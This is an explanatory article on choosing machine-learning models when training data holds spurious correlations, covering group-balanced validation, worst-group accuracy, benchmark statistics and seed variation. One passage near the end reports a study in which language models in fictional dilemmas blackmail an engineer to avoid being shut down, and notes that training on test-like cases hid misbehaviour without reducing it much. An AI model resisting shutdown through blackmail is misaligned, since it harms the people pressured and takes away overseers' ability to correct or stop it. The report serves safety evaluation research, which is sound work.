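# Choosing models that generalise out of distribution: the limits of in-distribution validation and the use of group-balanced validation sets

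## What is a validation set for, and what are groups and spurious correlations?

Model selection means choosing one model from a set of trained candidates. Developers usually score every candidate on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training, and keep the one with the highest score. This works well when the model will be used on the same kind of data, but badly when the training and validation data share a misleading pattern, such as water appearing behind the bird in nearly every photograph of a seabird. A model that responds to water then scores almost as well as one that responds to birds, but it fails on a gull in a forest. One remedy is a group-balanced validation set, in which rare cases such as seabirds on land count as much as common ones.

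### Candidates and the score that picks one

A classifier is a function that maps an input, such as a photograph, to a label. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, often millions of numbers, in small steps that lower its loss (a measure of error) on a few training examples at a time. Before a run begins, the developer chooses several settings, called hyperparameters. The learning rate sets the length of each step. Weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual examples. The random seed determines the order of the examples and any random starting values, so two runs that differ only in their seed end in different models. A single run can also produce many models, because the developer can save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, after each epoch (one full pass over the training data). The checkpoint from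 epoch 20 may behave quite differently from the one at epoch 200.

The number of candidate models grows quickly. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) drew 50 random combinations of hyperparameters for each training method and dataset, and ran each combination five times. On one small image dataset they trained for 360 epochs, so each method had 50 × 360 = 18,000 possible pairings of hyperparameters and stopping epoch. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to compare 20 training methods on 12 datasets.

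Comparing models' accuracy on the training data does not show which is best, because a large network can fit that data perfectly. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained standard image networks to 100% average accuracy on two training sets. Average accuracy on held-out images was 97.3% for one and 94.8% for the other, a difference that training accuracy did not show.

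The case for trusting a validation score rests on one assumption. Suppose the examples a model will meet in deployment follow some distribution P, and suppose the validation examples are independent draws from the same P. Then the fraction of validation examples that a fixed model classifies correctly is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy in deployment, and the estimate tightens as the set grows. The candidate with the best validation score is therefore, up to sampling noise, the best candidate to deploy. (Its winning score is slightly flattering, since luck helped it to win, which is why researchers report results on a third collection, the test set.)

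This argument requires the validation data to match deployment, but it doesn't require the training data to follow P. Developers usually build a validation set by splitting their collected data at random, which only guarantees that the validation data matches the training data. Such an in-distribution validation set is a sound guide to deployment if deployment also resembles the training data.

### Spurious attributes and groups

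A spurious attribute is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. In Waterbirds, the standard example, the spurious attribute is the background. Sagawa and colleagues made this dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water (oceans and natural lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird", and all other species are labelled "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land.

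A group consists of the examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses g = (y, a) for the group of examples with label y and spurious attribute a. Waterbirds has four groups because it has two kinds of bird and two kinds of background. The majority groups are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, do not follow the correlation.

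A classifier that looked only at the background and ignored the bird would label 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%, but would get every image in both minority groups wrong. Standard training does little to discourage this. Ye and colleagues explain that it minimises the average loss over all examples without accounting for the attribute, so it will favour the background if that is easier to learn than the shape of a bird. This also happens outside constructed datasets. Their survey describes networks for detecting pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in the chest X-rays of different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

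### Four ways to compute accuracy

A single model can have very different accuracies depending on how its results on the groups are combined. Take an invented validation set of 1,000 bird images, with invented results for one model:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 700 | 693 | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 75 | 60 | 80% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 15 | 60% |
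| Waterbirds on water | 200 | 192 | 96% |

Write n_g for the number of images in group g, a_g for the accuracy on that group, n for the total number of images and k for the number of groups. The four measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Σ n_g a_g / n | 960 / 1,000 = 96.0% |
| Group-balanced accuracy | Σ a_g / k | (99 + 80 + 60 + 96) / 4 = 83.75% |
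| Worst-group accuracy | min a_g over all groups | 60.0% |
| Worst-class accuracy | min over labels y of (correct images with label y / all images with label y) | min(753 / 775, 207 / 225) = 92.0% |

Average accuracy barely reflects errors on the 25 waterbirds on land. If the model got all of them wrong, its average would fall only from 96.0% to 94.5%. Worst-class accuracy is somewhat more sensitive to these errors but still obscures them, because waterbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by eight to one. However, it requires only the ordinary labels, whereas group-balanced and worst-group accuracy require group labels, which record the group each example belongs to. The names of these measures vary between papers. Yang and colleagues call the group-balanced measure "adjusted accuracy" and use "balanced accuracy" for the mean over classes.

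Researchers favour worst-group accuracy because it is the lowest accuracy the model can have when the proportions of the groups change. If the groups appear in deployment in proportions b_g, and the model's accuracy on group g is a_g, its overall accuracy is Σ b_g a_g. This is a weighted mean of the per-group accuracies, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The guarantee holds only if the distribution of examples within each group stays the same. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for changes between training and test data, calls a change in the proportions of familiar populations "subpopulation shift" and treats the arrival of populations absent from training as a separate problem.

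### The four standard benchmarks

Three other datasets often appear alongside Waterbirds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the classifier must decide whether each person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond, compared with 2% of the men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing") in the second sentence. Of the training pairs with such a word, 76% are contradictions. CivilComments contains reader comments on online articles, which the classifier must label as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. Among training comments that mention one, 16% are toxic, about twice the rate among the rest.

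The counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). The percentages are each group's share of its split.

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird, land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 467 (38.9%) |
| | Landbird, water | 184 (3.8%) | 466 (38.9%) |
| | Waterbird, land | 56 (1.2%) | 133 (11.1%) |
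| | Waterbird, water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 133 (11.1%) |
| CelebA | Not blond, female | 71,629 (44.0%) | 8,535 (43.0%) |
| | Not blond, male | 66,874 (41.1%) | 8,276 (41.7%) |
| | Blond, female | 22,880 (14.1%) | 2,874 (14.5%) |
| | Blond, male | 1,387 (0.9%) | 182 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction, no negation | 57,498 (27.9%) | 22,814 (27.7%) |
| | Contradiction, negation | 11,158 (5.4%) | 4,634 (5.6%) |
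| | Entailment, no negation | 67,376 (32.7%) | 26,949 (32.7%) |
| | Entailment, negation | 1,521 (0.7%) | 613 (0.7%) |
| | Neither, no negation | 66,630 (32.3%) | 26,655 (32.3%) |
| | Neither, negation | 1,992 (1.0%) | 797 (1.0%) |
| CivilComments | Non-toxic, no identity | 148,186 (55.1%) | 25,159 (55.7%) |
| | Non-toxic, identity | 90,337 (33.6%) | 14,966 (33.1%) |
| | Toxic, no identity | 12,731 (4.7%) | 2,111 (4.7%) |
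| | Toxic, identity | 17,784 (6.6%) | 2,944 (6.5%) |

The table of group counts in Idrissi and colleagues gives the same four numbers for Waterbirds but exchanges the names of the birds and the backgrounds, so the 56 images appear as landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, describe them as waterbirds on land, and the counts of LaBonte and colleagues agree.

A group can break a correlation without being rare. In CelebA, non-blond women go against the association between women and blond hair, but they are the largest group. Blond men are the group that matters there, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

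CivilComments exists in two versions. The version in the table has four groups and records only whether a comment mentions any of eight identities. The evaluation in *WILDS* treats each identity separately, which gives 16 groups that overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Worst-group accuracies from the two versions are not comparable, so LaBonte and colleagues leave results on the 16-group version out of their comparison.

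### The official Waterbirds validation split

In the table, each group's share of the validation set is within about a percentage point of its share of the training set for CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, but not for Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues kept the original photographs' official split into training and test data and set aside a random fifth of the training photographs for validation. In both the validation and test sets, they then placed half the birds of each class on land and half on water. They did this because a validation set of 1,199 images with the training proportions would have only about 14 waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy on that group, whereas the balanced set has 133. They could balance the backgrounds only because they were generating the images themselves. They also warned that a developer who splits the available data at random would get a skewed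 validation set, which would probably make tuning on worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

The official split is therefore not in-distribution. It has equal numbers for each group within each class, as *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) correctly states, but it is not fully group-balanced because landbirds make up 78% of it. *AIM* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classifiers, incorrectly describes the split's four groups as equal.

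The classifier that looks only at the background would score 95% on data with the training proportions but 50% on the official Waterbirds validation split. Plain accuracy on that split therefore heavily penalises reliance on the background, so a study that uses it to select models has not tested in-distribution validation. Worst-class accuracy for the model in the invented example would also fall, from 92% to (60 + 96) / 2 = 78%, with waterbirds split evenly between land and water. Both criteria nominally use no group labels, but here they benefit from the group labels used to build the split.

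The test set also has balanced backgrounds, so when Sagawa and colleagues report an average accuracy, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports that a standard model's test accuracy on Waterbirds is 99.3% for landbirds on land, 73.3% for landbirds on water, 72.6% for waterbirds on land and 96.3% for waterbirds on water. Weighting these by the training proportions gives the paper's reported average of 97.3%. Without the weighting, the share of test images classified correctly would be about 86%.

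### Training methods that recur

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training method, minimises the average loss over all training examples. It uses no group labels and is the baseline for most other methods.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains a model to minimise the average loss of the group where that loss is currently highest. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight and raises it while that group's loss is high, so every training example needs a group label. They found that group DRO helps little unless strong weight decay or early stopping prevents the network from fitting the training data perfectly, because a perfect fit brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves no worst group to improve.

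Just Train Twice (JTT) does not use group labels during training. Liu and colleagues first train an ERM model for a limited number of epochs and collect the training examples it gets wrong, many of which belong to minority groups. They then train a second model on data that repeats those examples many times (100 times in their best setting for Waterbirds). They chose the number of epochs and the number of repetitions, both extra hyperparameters, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

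Balancing the groups is simpler, and can be done by subsampling or reweighting. Subsampling discards examples until all groups are as small as the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 training images. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples from small groups more often, so that each training batch is balanced on average. Either technique can balance classes instead when group labels are missing. A related method, from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), trains a network by ERM and then refits only its final layer on a small group-balanced set.

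## Why does in-distribution validation stop telling models apart?

Rare groups barely affect in-distribution accuracy, so two models can differ by 25 points on the rare cases and still score within 0.2 points of each other overall. The model that handles those cases worse may even score higher.

### The weight of a rare group

Suppose a fraction p of the data belongs to minority groups. If a model's accuracy is A_maj on the majority groups and A_min on the minority groups, its in-distribution accuracy is

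A_ID = (1 − p) · A_maj + p · A_min

and the difference between two models' scores is

ΔA_ID = (1 − p) · ΔA_maj + p · ΔA_min

Any difference in minority accuracy therefore shrinks by the factor p before it reaches the score.

Take two invented models, with p = 5% and 1,200 validation images, about as many as Waterbirds has:

| | Majority (1,140 images) | Minority (60 images) | In-distribution accuracy |
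|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99.5% | 60% | 97.53% |
| Model B | 98% | 85% | 97.35% |

Model B gets 15 more minority images right than model A (51 against 36), but about 17 fewer majority images. Model A therefore gets about two more images right out of 1,200, although it misclassifies 40% of the minority images and model B misclassifies only 15%.

A lead of two images is well within sampling error. The standard error of an accuracy a, measured on n independent images, is √(a(1 − a)/n). This is about 0.45 points for each model, while their scores differ by only 0.175 points. Scoring both models on the same images does not help much, because the standard error of the difference is still between 0.47 and 0.65 points, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. If the developer repeated the comparison on many fresh sets of 1,200 images, A would score higher in only about 60% of them.

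The ranking also depends on p. B scores higher when its gain on the minority outweighs its loss on the majority, so when 25p > 1.5(1 − p), or p > 1.5/26.5 ≈ 5.7%. At p = 1%, A leads by 1.2 points. At p = 10%, B leads by 1.15 points, and with equal numbers from each group it would lead by almost 12. In general, a model that gains D points on the minority and loses d points on the majority scores higher only if p exceeds d/(d + D). The winner therefore depends on how many rare cases the developer happened to collect, which may be unrelated to how much errors on those cases matter.

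### Saturation, misranking and missing counterexamples

In-distribution validation can fail for three reasons that are easy to confuse, and collecting more in-distribution validation data fixes only one of them.

| Problem | When it arises | Effect of more in-distribution validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | The candidates' scores differ by less than the sampling error | The error shrinks and the true in-distribution ranking emerges |
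| Misranking | A shortcut raises in-distribution accuracy | The developer becomes more confident in the wrong model |
| No counterexamples | p = 0 | None, because A_min does not enter the score |

Saturation is common near the ceiling because candidates that all classify 98% or 99% of the majority correctly have little room to differ there, and p shrinks their differences elsewhere. The standard error falls with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many images. If p were 10% in the example, 4,800 images would put B's lead at roughly three to four standard errors, so the extra data would have been worth collecting. At p = 5%, however, saturation hides a misranking. The developer would need between 34,000 and 64,000 images before A's lead reached two standard errors, and that data would show only that A has the higher in-distribution accuracy. The developer would then deploy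 A with confidence.

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) measured saturation by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For each of several training lengths, he trained 60,000 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. After 64 epochs, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. Jordan then split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. The quarter of runs that did best on one half averaged only 0.02 points better than the rest on the other half, and the single best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

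The runs' errors were almost independent across test images. If a fraction ε_i of the runs misclassify image i, independence predicts that the variance of accuracy across runs on n test images is (1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i). The predicted standard deviation is 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. He estimated that the variance in the networks' true accuracy was about 20 times smaller than the variance in their test scores, so the seed with the best score owed its lead mostly to chance. Choosing it is harmless if deployment resembles the test set, because the candidates are almost equally good there. But Jordan found that when the test distribution differs from the training distribution, models trained from different seeds really do differ in quality.

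Misranking, by contrast, occurs when the shortcut contains information about the label that the intended features lack. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) show this with images of handwritten digits in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* They gave each image a colour and a patch that both predicted its label, and made the labels noisy enough that a classifier using only the digit's shape would be right about 75% of the time on any data. The standard model selected by in-distribution validation scored 90.2% on validation data and 50.6% on test data where the correlations had changed. A model that didn't use the shortcuts would have scored about 75% on both, so in-distribution validation would have rejected it for scoring about 15 points lower on the validation data.

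The same inversion appeared among models trained with a method that Chen and colleagues designed to resist shortcuts. In one version of the method, in-distribution selection chose models with 79.7% validation accuracy and 62.5% test accuracy. Oracle selection, which uses labelled data from the test distribution, chose models with 71.5% validation accuracy and 67.5% test accuracy. The digits are an extreme case because of heavy label noise. On a natural-language task in the same paper, switching to oracle selection changed test accuracy by less than 2.5 points for every method.

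Misranking can arise naturally in medical data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctors knew about the patient that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate classifier on such data has to use it. The ink would be missing in deployment, where the classifier is supposed to help doctors judge which lesions are suspicious. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, meaning that a model with the right behaviour cannot also have the best in-distribution score. A negative correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy can also appear across whole domains.

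When p = 0, the formula reduces to A_ID = A_maj. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls this a perfect spurious correlation, meaning that some groups are absent from the training data. The score then doesn't directly measure minority accuracy, and any remedy needs something other than more of the same labelled data. Model A would still beat model B by 1.5 points on this score, and even a small validation set would show the gap.

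A group missing from the sample is a less serious problem than a group missing from the distribution. If a developer drew 100 photographs with the Waterbirds training proportions, the chance of getting no waterbirds on land would be about 31%. Drawing more photographs would solve that problem, because the group is rare but still part of the distribution.

D'Amour and colleagues use epidemiology to give a simple example of missing information. A standard epidemic model has a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts, however precise, can determine that difference but not β and D separately. They fitted the same early counts from different starting values and obtained models that matched the data equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude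 apart. Epidemiologists resolve this with outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious.

### Early evidence from repeated training

The arithmetic shows that models with equal scores could differ on other data. To find out whether they do, researchers train the same model many times with different seeds and test every copy on data that breaks the correlations. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took one pretrained language model, BERT, and fine-tuned it (trained it further for a specific task) 100 times on MultiNLI, for three epochs each time. Only the starting values of the final classifier and the order of the training examples varied.

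All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 held-out MultiNLI examples. They also agreed closely on individual examples. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. All 100 were right on 6,526 examples, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

The researchers then tested the 100 copies on HANS, a test set that targets shortcuts in this task. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another whenever it reuses the same words. This works for many ordinary pairs but fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples that swap subject and object in this way, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Random guessing would give 50%, since HANS has only two answers. Across all examples where word overlap gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The copies were reasonably consistent on the other five main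 categories of HANS, so the variation was concentrated in examples where this shortcut fails.

These differences look systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research which found that the copies that did well on the word-overlap examples and those that failed lie in separate low-loss regions of parameter space (basins). Training had reached two kinds of solution that MultiNLI accuracy could not distinguish.

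D'Amour and colleagues extended this approach to images, medicine and genomics. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about the same held-out score on the training distribution, and they argue that the choice among those models is then arbitrary. This differs from the structural failure of the ink markings because a model with the right behaviour may be among the top scorers, but the developer has no reason to pick it based on its score. They link underspecification to a lack of "positivity", the condition that every relevant combination of features occurs in the data, so its purest form resembles the case p = 0.

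Their image study used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, trained with different seeds on the ImageNet photograph collection, and 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images. The table gives mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The first row is the ordinary test, the next four use corrupted versions of the same images, and ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

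| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A smaller test set cannot explain this, because the corrupted sets contain the same photographs. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not help predict which copies would do better on the corrupted sets, as all the confidence intervals for the correlation between the two included zero. However, the ResNet-50 spread was only two or three times the ordinary one on images with changed brightness and on ObjectNet.

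D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure by choosing different representatives from clusters of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All performed similarly on British patients, but their performance there had a rank correlation of only 0.135 with their performance on non-British patients. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease differed significantly more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier gave weaker evidence. Only one of the four skin types tested showed variation that sampling noise did not readily explain, and the researchers describe that result as exploratory.

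### Seed variation in recent work

Choosing between two training methods is harder than choosing between two trained models. A trained model is fixed, so its validation score is uncertain only because the validation set is a sample. A method produces a different model with each seed, and a developer who runs each method once sees only one of the models it could produce. In hyperparameter tuning, a setting may therefore look better only because its single run had a good seed.

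Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, estimated the effect on medical imaging research. For image segmentation, they write the squared standard error of the difference between methods A and B as SE² + δ_A² + δ_B², where SE comes from the limited size of the test set and each δ is the standard deviation of one method's score across seeds. Only SE shrinks as the test set grows. In their simulations with δ equal to 1 point, a difference had to exceed about 3 points to safely call one method better. A difference of about 1 point was unreliable however large the test set was.

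The exact thresholds may be too strict. Sanchez and colleagues took δ from studies whose test sets had between 16 and 188 cases. Jordan proved that the variance in scores on a finite test set is, on average, larger than the variance in true accuracy, so part of the 1 point is probably sampling noise. Sanchez and colleagues expect less overall variation on larger test sets, but note that variation within subgroups may remain large.

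A significance test that treats the test items as the only source of chance can find an effect that disappears when the developer retrains the model. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) compared language models trained on sets of different sizes. With one seed, errors on 1,000 test items fell steadily from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew, and the confidence interval for one of the drops excluded zero. With new seeds, the average error was about 4% at every size. In another language-model project, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), variance between training runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that researchers usually quote.

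Models that differ only in their random seed can perform almost identically in-distribution and very differently out of distribution. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used six seeds to fine-tune a speech-recognition model, with a 2-billion-parameter language model as its decoder, on 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings. The six models' word error rates (transcription errors as a percentage of words spoken) differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobooks, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The model with the best audiobook score had the worst Common Voice score, so a developer selecting on audiobooks would have chosen the worst of the six on Common Voice.

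Common Voice is harder, which accounts for part of the larger spread. To correct for this, Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation on each set by its average error. This relative spread was 1.1% on the clean audiobooks, 4.7% on more difficult audiobook recordings and 18.6% on Common Voice, so they attribute most of the increase to the change of domain. With an 8-billion-parameter decoder, results from three seeds spanned 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. Every run started from the same parameters, so random starting values did not cause the variation. Turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, left at least 78% of the seed variation in the four gaps between speaker groups that they tested. The most likely remaining cause is the order of the training examples.

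Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, traced the differences to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general data. They pretrained 278 small models with different seeds on text about the positions of 5,175 cities, including the distances between them, then fine-tuned each model to compute an angle from four cities. In the fine-tuning data and the in-distribution test, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The OOD test mixed the two regions. No mixed question appeared in the in-distribution data, so p was zero.

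The pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, and median in-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.89. OOD accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Yang and Park classed 15 of the 278 runs as good, with an OOD accuracy of at least 0.30. Only two of these were among the 27 runs with the lowest pretraining loss, about what a random draw would give. In-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.51 with OOD accuracy, but many runs that failed on mixed questions scored as well in distribution as runs that succeeded. The score separated the models somewhat better when the researchers limited how quickly fine-tuning could change a model's internal representation of the cities. In-distribution accuracies then ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and the correlation rose to 0.67. A validation score can contain indirect information about missing cases, but even here it predicted OOD accuracy only loosely.

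Ordinary language modelling shows a related pattern. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. The models came to agree faster and more reliably on frequent tokens (words or pieces of words) than on infrequent ones. An average over all tokens therefore gives most weight to the tokens where the choice of seed matters least.

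### Shortcuts in language-model fine-tuning

Like seeds, shortcuts in the fine-tuning data can produce candidates that look alike, because an evaluation built from the same data will reward those shortcuts. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied a shortcut based on sentence structure, using a training set of facts in which each subject area had its own grammatical template. For example, every fact about which country a place is in used one sequence of parts of speech, and facts about artistic genre used another. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open language model OLMo-2 on this data, then asked for the same facts using a template from a different subject area.

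| OLMo-2 Instruct model | Usual template | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 7 billion parameters | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| 13 billion parameters | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The three models scored within 2 points of each other on the usual templates but were 11 points apart on the unfamiliar ones. The model with the highest score on the usual templates had the lowest score on the unfamiliar ones. Three models are too few to establish an inverse relationship, but the in-domain scores would have been a poor basis for choosing among them. When Shaib and colleagues replaced key words with their opposites and left the grammar unchanged, the models still gave the trained answer at least 90% of the time. Testing only with correct sentences in the usual templates would not have revealed how little the models relied on meaning.

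Shaib and colleagues also tested models that they had not fine-tuned. On a sentiment task, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 0.69 with familiar templates to 0.36 with others. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not know which templates GPT-4o had seen in training, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. Sorting templates by the model's success makes some drop likely even without a shortcut.

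Shortcuts in training data do not always lower accuracy on broader data. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) added artificial patterns to 10% or 90% of their fine-tuning data. In one dataset, correct answers contained an irrelevant date. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, with two methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers, and evaluated 162 Llama models on broader data. Accuracy often fell when the pattern was more common, but in some arithmetic settings it stayed level or rose. The preference methods did better on arithmetic, and supervised fine-tuning did better on most tasks that required answering questions about a document. The study did not compare ways of selecting models, but its results suggest that a developer cannot avoid having to choose between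 models by always using the same training method.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour instead of accuracy. They tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Their main test averaged the misbehaviour rate over three such dilemmas. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

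Training on cases like the test had made the test in-distribution. Kutasov and colleagues report that this training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. They also trained a model on quite different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. This dataset had 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million in the first, yet the model did as well on the fictional dilemmas and better on the audit. The dilemma test alone could not have told the two models apart. The researchers add that training directly on cases like the test is risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

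## How much worst-group accuracy is lost by selecting on average accuracy?

On the four standard benchmarks, selecting models by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowers worst-group test accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the training method. The most complete evidence comes from Idrissi and colleagues, who applied both criteria to models from the same search. They found that the choice of criterion affected worst-group accuracy about twice as much as the choice between ERM and group DRO.

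### Seven methods on four benchmarks

Idrissi and colleagues compared ERM, JTT, group DRO and four balancing methods, which reweight or subsample either classes or groups. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate (0.00001 to 0.001), weight decay (0.0001 to 1) and batch size. For JTT, they also varied its two extra hyperparameters. They trained for 360 epochs on Waterbirds, 60 on CelebA and 7 on the two text datasets.

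For each method and dataset, the researchers picked the setting and epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of the chosen models on the test set, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
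| JTT | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which reached a standard deviation of 7.7 points for JTT on CelebA. The methods that train without group labels showed statistically significant differences only on CivilComments, where class subsampling did badly, and those that use group labels showed them only on MultiNLI, where group DRO did well.

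Idrissi and colleagues then selected models by average validation accuracy instead. They report the mean drop in worst-group accuracy over the four datasets, and the other columns below are calculated from it.

| Method | Selected on worst-group accuracy | Selected on average accuracy | Loss in points | Loss as a share of the first column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 | 21% |
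| JTT | 74.1% | 54.4% | 19.7 | 27% |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 63.1% | 13.1 | 17% |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 45.2% | 24.4 | 35% |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 | 22% |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 | 13% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 | 19% |

Yang and colleagues describe the loss in earlier work as "over 20%". Of the seven methods here, only class subsampling loses more than 20 percentage points, and Idrissi and colleagues advise against using it. The mean loss is 16.5 points, or about 22% of the original accuracy, so the description is defensible if it refers to relative loss.

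Selecting on truly in-distribution validation data may lose more worst-group accuracy than these figures suggest. Plain accuracy on the official Waterbirds validation split already penalises reliance on the background. Idrissi and colleagues mention no reweighting to undo this, and they report only the mean over datasets, so readers cannot exclude Waterbirds.

### Are group labels worth more in validation than in training?

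Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter most for model selection and "not so much during training". Comparing ERM with group DRO, which trains with group labels, allows a direct check:

| | Selected on average accuracy | Selected on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 57.9% | 73.5% |
| Group DRO | 65.6% | 80.5% |

Changing the selection criterion adds about 15 points of worst-group accuracy, about twice the 7 to 8 points gained by changing the method. Each gain is nearly the same whether or not the developer also makes the other change.

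A developer who can get group labels for only the training set or the validation set should label the validation set. ERM selected with group labels reaches 73.5% worst-group accuracy, while group subsampling, the best method that uses them only in training, reaches 68.4%. The validation set also takes less work to label because it is usually much smaller. Liu and colleagues found that JTT still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when they tuned it on a tenth of the validation set, or 119 images.

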